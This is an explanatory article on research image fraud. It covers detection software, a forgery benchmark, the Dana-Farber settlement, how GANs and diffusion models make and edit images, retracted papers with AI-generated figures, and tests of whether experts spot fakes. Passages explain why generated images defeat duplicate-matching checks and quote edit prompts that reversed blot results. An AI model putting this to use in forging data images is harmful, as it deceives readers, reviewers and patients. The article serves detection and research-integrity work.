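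These clues are easily lost. Resizing a figure blurs the old grid, and strong compression removes the noise. Cardenuto and colleagues examined 90,000 Western blots published as "raw data" and found serious quality problems in about 87% of them, often from compression or processing. Such damage can make a forensic analysis inconclusive. Honest figures can also have mixed noise and compression because researchers assemble them from panels with different histories, so a mismatch between panels is weak evidence of manipulation. It is harder to explain a mismatch within what should be a single exposure.

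### Imagetwin and Proofig

Bik now inspects images by eye and with two competing programs, Imagetwin and Proofig. According to Times Higher Education, both scan a paper's PDF or images for repeated elements and compare them with millions of published images. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* lists flipped, rotated and spliced blots among the things they look for. Imagetwin's database grew from 50 million to 75 million images in 2024, while Aquarius's team was using it.

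David checked 715 papers with relevant images in *Toxicology Reports*, first by eye and then with Imagetwin, and found duplications in 115. Imagetwin found 41 of these that David had missed by eye, including some with subtle cloning. Nobody knows how many duplications both methods missed, so the sensitivity of either can't be calculated from these results. In *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson object that the same person did the visual check and judged the software's results, which could have biased both.

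Imagetwin misses some duplications that people notice. Aquarius's team found several problematic papers only by eye. Imagetwin may also miss a duplication when it scans a whole PDF but find it when it scans the high-resolution figure alone, or the other way round. During the project, the program began to cover flow cytometry plots and gave fewer false alarms, so the team had to scan the papers several times.

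An image can't be matched if it isn't in the database. David suspects that this protects authors who copy from papers behind paywalls. To reduce the problem, Imagetwin compared all 608 haemorrhage papers directly with each other. But no database helps when an author photographs two separate areas of the same tissue slide and presents the photos as coming from two animals, because the photos share no pixels.

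Both products are proprietary. Cardenuto and colleagues warn that such tools often lack systematic evaluation and may give editors a false sense of security.

### A test on edited biomedical images

Researchers need many labelled examples to compare detection methods, but documented forgeries are scarce. *Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) presents a collection of 581,865 biomedical images, of which 534,060 are artificial forgeries. The rest are real images from published papers, including a test set with known duplications.

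The forgeries were made in three ways. In some, a program outlined a cell cluster or band and then copied, turned or resized it, as in conventional editing. In others, a generative model filled in or replaced the outlined region. In the rest, the model was also given a written instruction, for example to erase a cluster of dividing cells as if to suppress a result. The forgeries include duplications between images or within one image, abrupt joins, and removals.

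Nandi and Natarajan also trained their own detector, Integscan, and compared it with older methods on the real test set. They scored the methods with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect results:

| Method | Duplication between images | Duplication within an image |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT (keypoints) | 0.142 | – |
| ORB (keypoints) | 0.207 | – |
| DF-PCT (dense matching) | – | 0.569 |
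| TruFor (neural network) | 0.409 | 0.336 |
| MONet (neural network) | 0.438 | – |
| Integscan | 0.776 | 0.793 |

If half the images were fake and a method was equally accurate on the fake and real ones, a coefficient of 0.776 would mean 89% correct answers, and 0.142 would mean 57%. On blots alone, the two keypoint methods scored 0.113 and 0.087. Blots are hard for them because genuine bands look alike and a smooth background has few distinctive points. The test did not include Imagetwin or Proofig.

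Integscan's lead is large, but the real test set contains only duplications. The evidence for erased or replaced regions comes from artificial forgeries, which Nandi and Natarajan acknowledge may not represent fraud carried out in several steps or across several panels. The detector also depends on being trained on the right type of image. On the instruction-guided forgeries, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 78.9% overall but fell to 63.4% on flow cytometry plots when the training data included no such plots. In a comparison of Integscan's components, the paper gives an F1 score of 97.4% for duplications between images in the real test set, where the coefficient for marking the right pixels was only 0.604. That F1 score is hard to reconcile with the other results.

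### The Dana-Farber case

The most expensive recent case of image reuse began with David checking published papers between jobs. In late 2023, while writing about a surgeon at another cancer centre, he followed the surgeon's co-authors to the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, a Harvard affiliate. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2024), he searched by eye and with Imagetwin, moving from one suspect researcher to that person's frequent collaborators.

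In *Dana-Farberications at Harvard University*, published on the blog For Better Science on 2 January, David (2024) pointed to blot bands that seemed to be copies of each other down to their edges, and to a rectangle, cloned from a neighbouring lane, that covered something in a blot. David also argued that one figure presented a few mice as many by repeating the same scans under different treatments and dates. David matched the scans by the position of tails and feet and by the noise around the animals. Some of the papers were by Dana-Farber's leaders, and others had drawn comments on PubPeer years before.

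Dana-Farber announced on 22 January that it was asking journals for retractions and corrections (Fortune, 2024). There were to be six retractions and 31 corrections, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Top Harvard Cancer Institute Will Retract Six Studies and Correct 31 More*. David had named 58 studies.

On 22 April David sued the institute under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The complaint covered 95 studies, according to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025). David alleged that Dana-Farber had used fraudulent images in papers and grant applications to obtain money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

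The parties settled in December 2025. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), Dana-Farber admitted that 14 papers funded by six NIH grants contained misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Researchers had reused images for different conditions, mice or time points, or had rotated, magnified or stretched them. Their supervisor had not overseen them sufficiently. The institute also admitted that another researcher had obtained four grants after describing a 2015 *Nature Medicine* article in the applications without disclosing its image problems, which included blot bands stretched and reused for a second experiment. David's blog post had listed the same article.

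Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million plus interest, including about $8.6 million in restitution. David's share was 17.5%, or $2,625,000. The case took 20 months, and a lawyer quoted by Retraction Watch said such cases usually take at least three years. The evidence was unusually easy to obtain because most of it was in published papers and public comments.

The admissions cover far fewer papers than the complaint. They concern the images, supervision and the use of grant money, but do not establish who altered the images or why. The Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* states that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

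### When there is nothing to match

David could show readers two mice in the same position or two bands with the same edges. They could check the claim by looking, without knowing who had made the figure or having access to the laboratory. With generated images, readers have no such pair to compare. If a model produces one new picture of cells for the "treated" panel and another for the "untreated" panel, the outlines and specks differ, as they would in two real photographs. The program finds no matching keypoints, or a few chance pairs that fit no common movement, just as it would with an honest figure. A larger database wouldn't help, because the image has no earlier copy. Cardenuto and colleagues report that integrity experts expect paper mills to use such "never-before-seen images" sooner or later.

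Matching still works if a paper mill sells the same generated image to several customers. It can also expose some AI edits, because an edited image keeps most of its original pixels and a search can link it to the source if the source is in the database. When a generated image appears only once, an investigator has to look for traces of the generator in the image or ask the authors for the raw data.

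## How generative models make and alter scientific images

A generator learns from many examples what a kind of image looks like, then turns random numbers into a new image of that kind. Duplicate searches fail on generated images because the generator doesn't assemble them from stored pieces of other pictures. Most of the fake scientific images that researchers have made for study come from two designs, the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the diffusion model.

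### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, receives a list of random numbers, z, and outputs an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks adjust the same quantity, in opposite directions:

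min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, first over real images x and then over generated ones. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, who both improve until nobody can tell the fake money from the genuine.

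Suppose a GAN in training makes too few blots with faint bands, so that these are three times as common among real images as among generated ones. The best possible discriminator would then give a faint-banded blot a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, of being real. The generator can fool the discriminator better by making more of them. Once every type of blot is equally common in both sets, even the best possible discriminator can only assign each blot a probability of 0.5.

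The generator can also fail by turning many different random inputs into the same picture, which would leave a forger with duplicates again.

### Diffusion models

A GAN produces its image in one pass, while a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this approach could produce high-quality images. Training runs the other way, by adding noise to real images. A program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

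xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The step number t goes up to 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' model, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Pixel values in x₀ run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The noise has a separate random value for every pixel, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Take the blot with a background of 200 and a strong band of 60 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On the new scale these become 0.57 and −0.53, a difference of 1.10. The noise gradually swamps that difference:

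| ᾱₜ | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Remaining difference between background and band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.11 |

The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the step number t and predicts the noise ε. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture underneath. In the middle row of the table, a band pixel of −0.53 with noise of 0.8 becomes 0.71 × (−0.53 + 0.8), or 0.19. A network that correctly predicts 0.8 can work back to −0.53. If it predicts 0.7, it gets −0.43, a brightness of 73 instead of 60. One pixel's value is not enough to determine how much of it is noise, so the network must also use the surrounding pixels and what it has learned about how bands and backgrounds usually look.

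To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat until a clean image remains. Different starting noise produces a different image. To let users control the content, developers train the network with captions so that it removes noise in a way that fits a written description.

### Editing by written instruction

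Earlier generative editing tools typically required the user to mark a region for the model to fill in, but instruction editing needs only a sentence describing the change. According to the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), InstructPix2Pix was the first model to learn to edit images from human instructions.

*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) adds two inputs to a diffusion model: the picture to be edited and a written instruction. From these and a noisy image, the network predicts the noise in the edited version. It learned from 454,445 examples, each containing an instruction and pictures from before and after the edit. Because few such examples exist, a language model wrote most of the instructions and an image model generated the pictures. Although it was trained on generated pictures, the network could also edit real photographs.

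Following the instruction more closely tends to preserve less of the original picture. Brooks and colleagues balance the two by comparing the network's predictions with and without each input, the picture and the instruction. The program can then amplify the picture's influence to keep more of the original, or the instruction's influence to change more. An edit can fail by leaving the picture nearly as it was or by altering things the user wanted to keep.

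Newer systems combine generation and editing. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that edits a picture if given one and otherwise creates one from scratch. The model takes three to five seconds to produce an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Like many current generators, this model works on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder turns the picture into a smaller set of numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. This process loses some detail even when nobody requests an edit. On a test set of 4,096 pictures, the scores that Batifol and colleagues report correspond to a typical error of about 7 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 14 for an older encoder from the Stable Diffusion family.

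When a model edits a picture by instruction, it can also redraw the parts that the instruction leaves alone, with small changes. Keypoint matching should often still work despite these changes. Tests that look for a patch with different noise have less to detect, because the same decoder produced both the altered band and its surroundings.

### From GAN blots to general-purpose tools

In November 2020, Chang Qi, Jian Zhang and Peng Luo posted an early demonstration of a GAN they had trained to produce Western blots. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2024) report in *ChatGPT's ability to generate realistic experimental images poses a new challenge* that human observers could not identify the fakes, and that few people had the skill to use a GAN this way. Qi, Zhang and Luo also co-wrote that letter.

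In 2022 the journal *Patterns* published two warnings. *Image fraud gets a boost from AI* (Advanced Science News, 2022) reports that one came from a group including Yu, a computer scientist at Xiamen University, who made fake blots and images of cancer cells. In the other, *AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a GAN trained on a large collection of images to produce new pictures of stained cells and tumour tissue. Another type of model learned from a single image and produced variations with the same overall appearance but different details. This type of model could also add or remove cells in a picture.

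A dishonest author could use these variations to pass off somebody else's micrograph as an independent result, and a program that searches for duplicates would find no matching details.

Gu and colleagues knew of no reported case of such fraud. Their models' images were only 512 by 512 pixels, so the team recommended that journals ask for high-resolution raw data, which generators of the time struggled to imitate. Resolution is less of an obstacle now that Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, can output 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, or 64 times as many.

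The need for large image collections also shrank. The essay *Preventative studies should begin now for detecting AI-generated microscopy images* (2023) noted that suitable open-source programs and data sets were already widely available. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (2024), Hartung, Reuter and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a publicly available diffusion model, to stained sections of mouse kidney. They made one version with 15 real images and another with only three. The 15-image version produced more convincing fakes, but even the fakes from the three-image version fooled some participants. The model had already learned about pictures in general, so it needed few examples of this tissue.

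With chatbots, people can make scientific images without training a model. Zhu and colleagues used ChatGPT with the image model DALL-E 3 to make images of blood smears, fluorescent and stained tissue, and Western blots. They judged the smears and fluorescence images good enough to fool some people with little laboratory experience, but found the results less realistic than those made by GANs.

That gap had narrowed by 2025, when doctoral researcher Nadiia Davydiuk used ChatGPT to make electron micrographs of materials that do not exist. According to Chemistry World, one showed twisted tubes that the team named "nano-cheetos" after a corn snack. Davydiuk's group leader, Quinn Besford, could not tell the images from real ones. A fake like this can support a claim about a new material, because readers have no earlier image of the material to compare it with.

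General-purpose tools then improved quickly. Google launched the first Nano Banana in August 2025 and the Pro version in November, and OpenAI followed with GPT Image 1.5 in December, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Google product manager Raisinghani describes more accurate text in images and says people were already using the first version for local edits. Google product managers Fortin and Alessio announced faster editing in February 2026 in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*.

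OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports improvements in instruction following, realism and dense text. In one mode, the system can also reason and search the web before generating an image. By September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reported edits that keep more of the original image's details. The safety tests in the later card cover nine groups of requests, including sexual, violent and political images. No group is named for research fraud, though it might fall under "nonviolent wrongdoing".

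Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make an altered version of each of 52 Western blots and tumour photographs from 16 published studies. The altered images kept the look of the originals but changed the apparent direction of the result, and expert reviewers did no better than chance at telling them apart. Because the team discarded failed attempts, the experiment shows that such edits are possible for these two types of image, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

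### Invented data, altered data and illustrations

A fully generated data image, such as the picture of the nano-cheetos, has no original camera or microscope file and can show an experiment that never took place.

An AI-edited data image starts as a real picture, of cells, mice or a membrane for example, which the author alters to show a different result. Zhu and colleagues warned about this in 2024, giving the example of a researcher who strengthens or weakens selected bands in a blot. They expected such mixtures of real and generated content to be harder to detect. The real parts already have the correct textures, proportions and laboratory clutter that a generator would otherwise have to invent.

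An edited image has an original, which may still be on a laboratory computer and contradict the published version. Editing one's own result is falsification, but an author who edits an image from someone else's paper and presents it as the result of a new experiment is fabricating that experiment.

Generating illustrations is a legitimate use of these models, and some systems specialise in it. In PaperBanana, several AI agents look up reference figures, plan the content and style, draw the figure, and then criticise and revise it. AutoFigure produces and refines illustrations from long scientific texts. Both are meant to produce figures that are ready for publication.

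The same general-purpose models can serve all of these purposes. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5 to build a test collection for detectors. They generated 13,706 illustrations, 19,772 overview diagrams and 117,329 "experimental figures" from the text and figures of published papers. The experimental figures reproduce the appearance and meaning of published results but are not based on new measurements.

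### Spectra, plots and data files

An image model draws a chart as shapes, without calculating the height of each bar from a table, so a bar labelled 40 might reach 46 on the axis. A reader can sometimes detect such a chart by measuring the bars against the axis.

That check fails if the forger invents the numbers first. A language model can write a table of plausible values, and ordinary software can then plot them exactly. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in *JAMA Ophthalmology* by Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare, which showed that ChatGPT could create a realistic medical data set to support a conclusion chosen in advance. A chart made from such data would contain no trace of an image generator, so any evidence of fraud would have to come from the numbers or the records of how they were collected.

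The same approach works for spectra. Chemistry World reported in 2022 that scientists were worried image-generating AI could produce fake pictures of spectra, though their concern was not based on a documented case. A fake picture is less convincing than a fake data file, because a chemist can ask for the file, replot it and examine individual peaks.

Zhu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT could in theory generate a whole paper, including the text, raw data and images. But these parts would have to agree with one another to survive close scrutiny, and copying the look of each part separately doesn't ensure that they do.

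### Which traces disappear and which errors remain

Conventional editing often leaves stray straight lines and repeated areas. "With AI-generated images, those hallmarks are gone," the image integrity consultant Mike Rossner told Chemistry World. According to Gu and colleagues, nothing repeats because each image starts from different random noise, and there are no joins because the model produces the whole image in one process. The generator may still leave statistical traces of its own.

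Some image generators mark their output. OpenAI attaches provenance information and an invisible watermark to images from ChatGPT Images 2.0. In June 2026, the *Journal of Membrane Science* and Lanzhou University began investigating a paper whose graphics reportedly bore the visible watermark of the chatbot Doubao, according to Global Times' *Lanzhou University launches investigation into its faculty member's paper* (2026).

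Other errors arise because a generated image can look realistic without being accurate. A ruler in a generated photograph may have the usual colours, numerals and fine lines, but the wrong number of lines. In November 2026, readers noticed rulers with 12 divisions per centimetre in a cancer paper. The Beijing News report *医学实验图片疑似AI生成？* (熊 and 冯, 2026) confirmed the count and also found "Human" instead of "Hunan" in the authors' address. Such a ruler is hard to explain if the photograph is real and the ruler is an ordinary one. The misspelt address is much weaker evidence, since people make such mistakes when typing. Officials had ordered an investigation, but nobody had established that AI made the images.

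Misspelt or meaningless labels used to be a common sign that an image was generated. They are becoming less useful as image generators get better at text, and an author can also add correct labels separately. Correct labels are therefore weak evidence that an image is real.

Biological errors can be harder for a forger to notice. Luo and colleagues advise reviewers to look for bands that do not match the expected protein weights and for tumours that grow at impossible rates. Gu and colleagues point out that a model can combine features that do not occur together in nature, such as a protein in the wrong part of the cell. But an unexpected location can also be a discovery, so a reader needs other evidence before treating it as a sign of fraud.

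Reviewers can also compare an image with the rest of the paper. Suppose a photograph shows a roughly round tumour 20 millimetres wide, but the paper's graph gives its volume as 500 cubic millimetres. A sphere of that width has a volume of about 4,200 cubic millimetres, so the photograph and the graph can't both be right. Reviewers couldn't tell from the comparison alone whether someone edited the photograph or an honest author mixed up two mice or mislabelled an axis. But the journal would have reason to ask about the mismatch and request the original image and the tumour measurements.

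## Generated images found in published papers

Readers have caught generated images in published papers mainly by spotting mistakes of this kind. The better-documented cases differ greatly in seriousness. Some authors published illustrations that made no sense, two doctors edited a real photograph without saying so, and a Chinese university found that some of its staff had fabricated data and figures.

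### Illustrations that make no sense

In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a paper about the stem cells that produce sperm. One figure was a cartoon of a rat with a penis taller than its body, surrounded by labels such as "testtomcels" and "dck". Three more figures, which supposedly showed signalling pathways, were also full of meaningless words, according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. Academics on social media quickly noticed the figures. The authors had stated next to the rat figure that they made it with the image generator Midjourney.

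Frontiers allowed authors to use such tools if they disclosed them and checked the figures for accuracy. The authors broke this policy by not checking the figures. The publisher said that a reviewer had asked for changes to the figures and that the authors had not responded. One of the US reviewers told the news site Motherboard that they had assessed only the paper's scientific merit and that the decision about the figure was up to Frontiers.

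The journal retracted the paper on 16 February, three days after publishing it, Gizmodo reported. In a post on X, Frontiers thanked its readers and credited "the crowdsourcing dynamic of open science" with the quick correction, according to VentureBeat. But the publisher also said that a reviewer had objected before publication.

On 19 November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a similar case, a paper about diagnosing autism with AI. Its first figure showed a child pointing at nothing, a parent fused to a slab of concrete, a bicycle with an impossible seat and the label "Factor Fexcectorn". Several sleuths flagged the figure on PubPeer and questioned the data, the references and the description of the AI model. The newsletter nobreakthroughs followed up their questions in *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* and found that the references existed. Nick Erickson, one of the people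 listed with the model's code, had only glanced at the paper but said it got the model's name and purpose partly wrong. Erickson still thought the model was a reasonable choice for the paper's 120 cases.

The author did not answer the newsletter's questions. The journal's editor-in-chief, Rafal Marszalek, blamed the failure on human error by the handling editor and said two independent reviewers had supported the paper after two rounds of review. The journal added a warning on 28 November and retracted the paper in December. The site hosting an earlier version, *Bridging the Gap* (2025), then withdrew that version too.

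A nonsensical illustration suggests that neither the author nor the reviewers looked at the figure carefully. This gives readers a reason to check the rest of the paper, though the illustration does not make the data false. Marszalek cited problems with both the methodology and the figure as grounds for the retraction.

### The tape measure in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts that doctors had taken from the airways of an 87-year-old man. His lungs had been damaged in a forest fire. A tape measure at the top showed the size of the casts.

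A PubPeer commenter noticed that the measuring tape in the image appeared to start at 30 or 40. Between those two marks, the numbers ran 1, 3, something unreadable, 4, four more unreadable ones and 9. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports that Xiangdong Mu, one of the two authors, said the patient was critically ill and somebody had put the tape down crookedly in the rush. Mu said the authors had only straightened and moved it, which scrambled the numbers but did not affect the scale or any clinical detail.

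The journal retracted the item on 29 April. In the notice, the authors wrote that they had not known the journal's policies on image manipulation and had used an AI tool to move the ruler to the top of the image.

Mu's account is plausible, but the tool did more than move the ruler. Cutting out a ruler and pasting it elsewhere would leave the numbers legible and in order. The scrambled numbers mean that the model redrew at least part of the ruler, so readers can't rely on it to measure the casts. The model may have changed the casts too. The published image alone can't rule this out, but comparing it with the original photograph could, and Mu said the authors had sent their raw images to the journal.

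Readers of Retraction Watch disagreed about the penalty. One saw an honest mistake and suggested that the journal could have published a correction with the unedited picture. Another asked how anyone could trust the rest of the image if the authors had let AI alter the scale. An editor could check by comparing the image with the original file, and if the casts matched, a correction would have been defensible. The edit would then be inappropriate rather than fraudulent, in the Council of Science Editors' terms, and much less serious than inventing a patient.

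Haihong E, a computer scientist in Beijing whose team develops detection tools, told Times Higher Education that many kinds of image manipulation are so common partly because researchers regard them as minor modifications.

### The ruler with 12 divisions

The paper with the odd rulers, published in the *Journal of Translational Medicine* on 22 December 2025, reported that microplastics make nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer of the upper throat, more malignant. The rulers became national news in China almost 11 months later. 熊 and 冯 found rulers with 12 divisions per centimetre on two pages of the paper.

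In *一把“1厘米12格”的尺子，牵出湘雅二院论文诸多怪异处*, 喻 and 马 (2026) interviewed one of the people who had posted about the ruler, a man with a biomedical background whom the press identified only as Mr Liang. He had downloaded the paper to check what others were saying about it and considered the ruler a typical AI error. Some users claimed that the mouse tumours in the photographs were minced shrimp. Liang said he could not confirm this and left the more technical questions to specialists.

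*9.7分论文用“虾滑”冒充肿瘤？* (2026), from the medical site 丁香园, reports that the criticism on PubPeer went further. One commenter thought it highly likely that AI had generated the tumour photographs and the fluorescence micrographs. Another also suspected image reuse and asked the authors for the original microscope files, uncropped photographs and laboratory records.

Central South University, which the authors' hospitals belong to, announced its findings on 19 November, two days after the first newspaper report. Its experts had examined the raw data and the laboratory and submission records, and had interviewed the people involved. According to the notice, which the Beijing News reproduced, the paper contained fabricated and falsified data and figures, listed authors improperly and violated research ethics. The university also found fabricated and falsified data and figures in two 2026 papers, one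 in *Cell Death & Disease* and one in *Scientific Reports*.

It lowered two researchers' professional grade, barred them from promotion, awards and recruiting graduate students for five years, and barred them from publicly funded research for ten. Two others received both bans for five years. When 喻 and 马 published their article on 18 November, the journal had neither retracted the paper nor issued a statement about it.

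The university has established misconduct, but its notice did not mention AI, and it has not established that a generator made the pictures. The ruler is strong evidence of a generated or AI-edited photograph, but the finding of fabricated figures would also fit real photographs of the wrong animals, or of shrimp. None of the retractions described above involved a wholly generated data image.

### Suspicions in materials science

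In materials science and chemistry, suspected cases are easier to find than proven ones. Schneider (2026), in *How AI will end science fraud*, writes that chemists used to spend hours faking spectra by stitching pieces together in graphics software, and that AI tools can now generate flawless data, including raw data. The post credits a sleuth who goes by Dayo Maor and questions the work of a nanotechnology researcher. The accusations are unresolved, and AI's ability to produce a convincing spectrum is not evidence that it produced any of this researcher's spectra.

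Schneider adds that AI can find tiny duplications inside spectra that look innocuous. Every measured spectrum has small random wiggles that do not repeat between measurements or within the same curve. If the same wiggles appear twice, somebody probably pasted them. A model can generate a new curve without repeating any, so this method is better at exposing stitched spectra than generated ones.

A paper in the *Journal of Membrane Science* was under investigation in June 2026. Its graphics reportedly carried the watermark of the chatbot Doubao. Such a watermark is good evidence that the chatbot produced or edited the picture. The seriousness of the offence depends on whether the picture is an illustration or data.

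According to Chemistry World, materials scientists published generated electron micrographs of "nano-cheetos" in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2025. They intended no deception and wanted to warn their colleagues about such fakes.

### Why the known cases can't show how common the fraud is

Anyone who looked closely could see the mistakes that gave these images away, so the authors could have found them and either corrected them or generated another picture. Mu told Retraction Watch that the scrambled numbers would have been very easy to fix with AI, and that the authors had chosen not to. Somebody who wanted to deceive readers would have fixed such mistakes. The known cases are therefore mostly failed or careless uses of generators, and they give little idea of how many successful forgeries there are.

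The time each image took to cause trouble also supports this. The rat took three days, the tape measure 11 days and the autism figure less than three weeks, while the ruler with 12 divisions went almost 11 months without a public scandal. The rat was absurd at first sight, but readers had to count the ruler's lines to find the mistake. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* has far more readers than most journals. Still, a picture without visible mistakes might never attract attention.

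Sleuths also see many images that they suspect but can't prove are fake. Bik told *Nature* of seeing "tonnes of papers" and thinking that "these Western blots do not look real – but there's no smoking gun", in a remark quoted in The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*. Bik said that looking weird is not enough evidence to write to an editor. Counts of known cases leave these papers out, but including them all would not give a reliable total, because some authentic blots also look weird.

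Any count of published papers with generated images depends heavily on whether it includes unproven cases. Bik once thought that the images in the more than 600 tadpole papers might be AI-generated, and those papers alone could outnumber all the proven cases.

The trend in known cases cannot show whether the fraud is growing. Suppose that journals publish 200 papers with generated data images in one year and readers expose 5% of them, or 10 papers. The next year journals publish 1,000 such papers, but the generators have improved and readers expose only 1%, which is again 10 papers. The fraud has grown fivefold with no change in the number of known cases. A rise in known cases would also be ambiguous, because it could come from more fraud, more careless forgers or more people checking images.

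Experts have tried to get around this with indirect arguments. After the rat affair, Bik wrote that if such botched illustrations could pass peer review so easily, more realistic generated figures had probably already entered the literature. The affair is good evidence that peer review would not stop a realistic fake, but it doesn't show how many people had submitted one. According to The Week, most of the falsified images that sleuths were finding had come out years earlier, which experts took as a sign that newer fakes were more polished. They may be right, but sleuths have also had more time to examine the older papers.

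Popular Science reports that over five million articles are published each year. If one in a thousand contained a generated data image, that would be more than 5,000 papers a year. The handful of known cases is consistent with a yearly total that high, or with one of only a few dozen.

Bik, Casadevall and Fang estimated how common image duplication was by examining every paper in a defined set. A survey of generated images could select its papers the same way, but the examiners would have no matching panel to compare with a suspicious image to confirm that it was fake.

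A standard statistical method can sometimes estimate how many cases everyone has missed. Suppose two sleuths search the same papers independently. One finds 20 fakes and the other finds 30, including 10 that both found. The second sleuth found half of the first one's fakes, which suggests that the second sleuth finds about half of all fakes, so the total should be about 60. But the method assumes that every fake is about equally easy to find. If another 500 fakes have no visible mistakes, both sleuths will miss them and the estimate will still be 60.

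A better estimate may become possible later. Kevin Patrick, a sleuth who has published realistic fakes to show how easy they are to make, expects technology to catch up with today's forgeries because they will eventually look crude. Investigators could then examine a random sample of papers from these years. They would have only compressed copies of the figures, unless the authors had kept the raw data.

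## Whether experts can recognise generated images

Bik told Times Higher Education that generative AI can produce data sets and photos "that look absolutely convincing". Researchers have tested this by mixing fake images with real ones and asking people who work with such images to tell them apart. The experts' accuracy ranged from roughly chance in some experiments to well above it in others.

### Stained kidney tissue

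The largest test used stained sections of mouse kidney. Hartung and colleagues recruited participants at German universities, and 816 people completed the online survey. The 526 who said they were familiar with tissue images counted as experts and the other 290 as non-experts. Each participant saw 16 images, one at a time and without scale bars, and called each one "genuine" or "AI-generated". Eight were genuine, four came from the model that the team had adapted with three real images, and four came from the version adapted with 15. Participants knew that some images might be fake, but not how many.

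Experts classified 69.3% of the images correctly and non-experts 54.5%. The experts' sensitivity and specificity were both 69%, and the non-experts' were 55% and 54%, so neither group was biased towards calling images real or generated.

The number of images used to adapt the model mattered almost as much as the participants' background. The odds ratios that the team reports imply roughly these shares of correct answers:

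| | Genuine images | Fakes from the 3-image model | Fakes from the 15-image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 69% | 76% | 63% |
| Non-experts | 54% | 62% | 49% |

The experts' accuracy thus fell by about 13 percentage points with twelve more example images. Hartung and colleagues point out that a real forger could easily collect far more examples, generate hundreds of pictures and publish only the best one.

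The people classed as experts in this study were mostly students, with an average age of 23, and the typical participant spent about seven seconds on an image. The team accepts that an experienced pathologist might do better, but smaller tests with pathologists give little support for this. In *Latent Diffusion Models with Image-Derived Annotations for Enhanced AI-Assisted Cancer Diagnosis*, pathologists had a median sensitivity and specificity of 55% on tissue images from a diffusion model. *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals* reports that four pathologists did no better than chance on 40 real and 40 generated images of kidney cancer.

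Ten of Hartung's experts got all 16 images right, about five times as many as expected from the group's average accuracy. Some people may be unusually good at recognising generated images, though the team did not retest these experts on new ones.

### Micrographs of nanomaterials

Davydiuk, Besford and their colleagues, who made the "nano-cheetos", surveyed 250 scientists anonymously for their 2025 article in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They used six real microscopy images and a generated counterpart of each, according to Chemistry World. Participants saw either the real image or the generated one and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure", says CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), a Hamburg research cluster to which one of the team belongs. The scientists could not tell real images from most of the fakes.

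With 250 participants, the survey gives a good idea of how convincing these particular fakes were, but six pairs are too few to represent micrographs of nanomaterials in general. The "unsure" option also makes the results hard to compare with those of other tests, in which guessing gives 50% correct answers. A reviewer who is unsure hasn't been fooled and can still ask for the instrument file.

Besford thinks the field's preference for flawless images makes the problem worse, and told Chemistry World that the community "needs to get back to appreciating dirt". Reviewers who expect every particle to be perfect won't suspect an image that looks too perfect.

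### Blots and tumours with altered results

The experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest to fraud in a biomedical paper, because its fake images reversed real findings. The test set contained 52 authentic blots and tumour photographs and an AI-edited version of each. The team made the edits by typing requests such as "preserve the background and reverse the protein trend". They needed five to ten attempts on average to get a satisfactory image, which they used without retouching.

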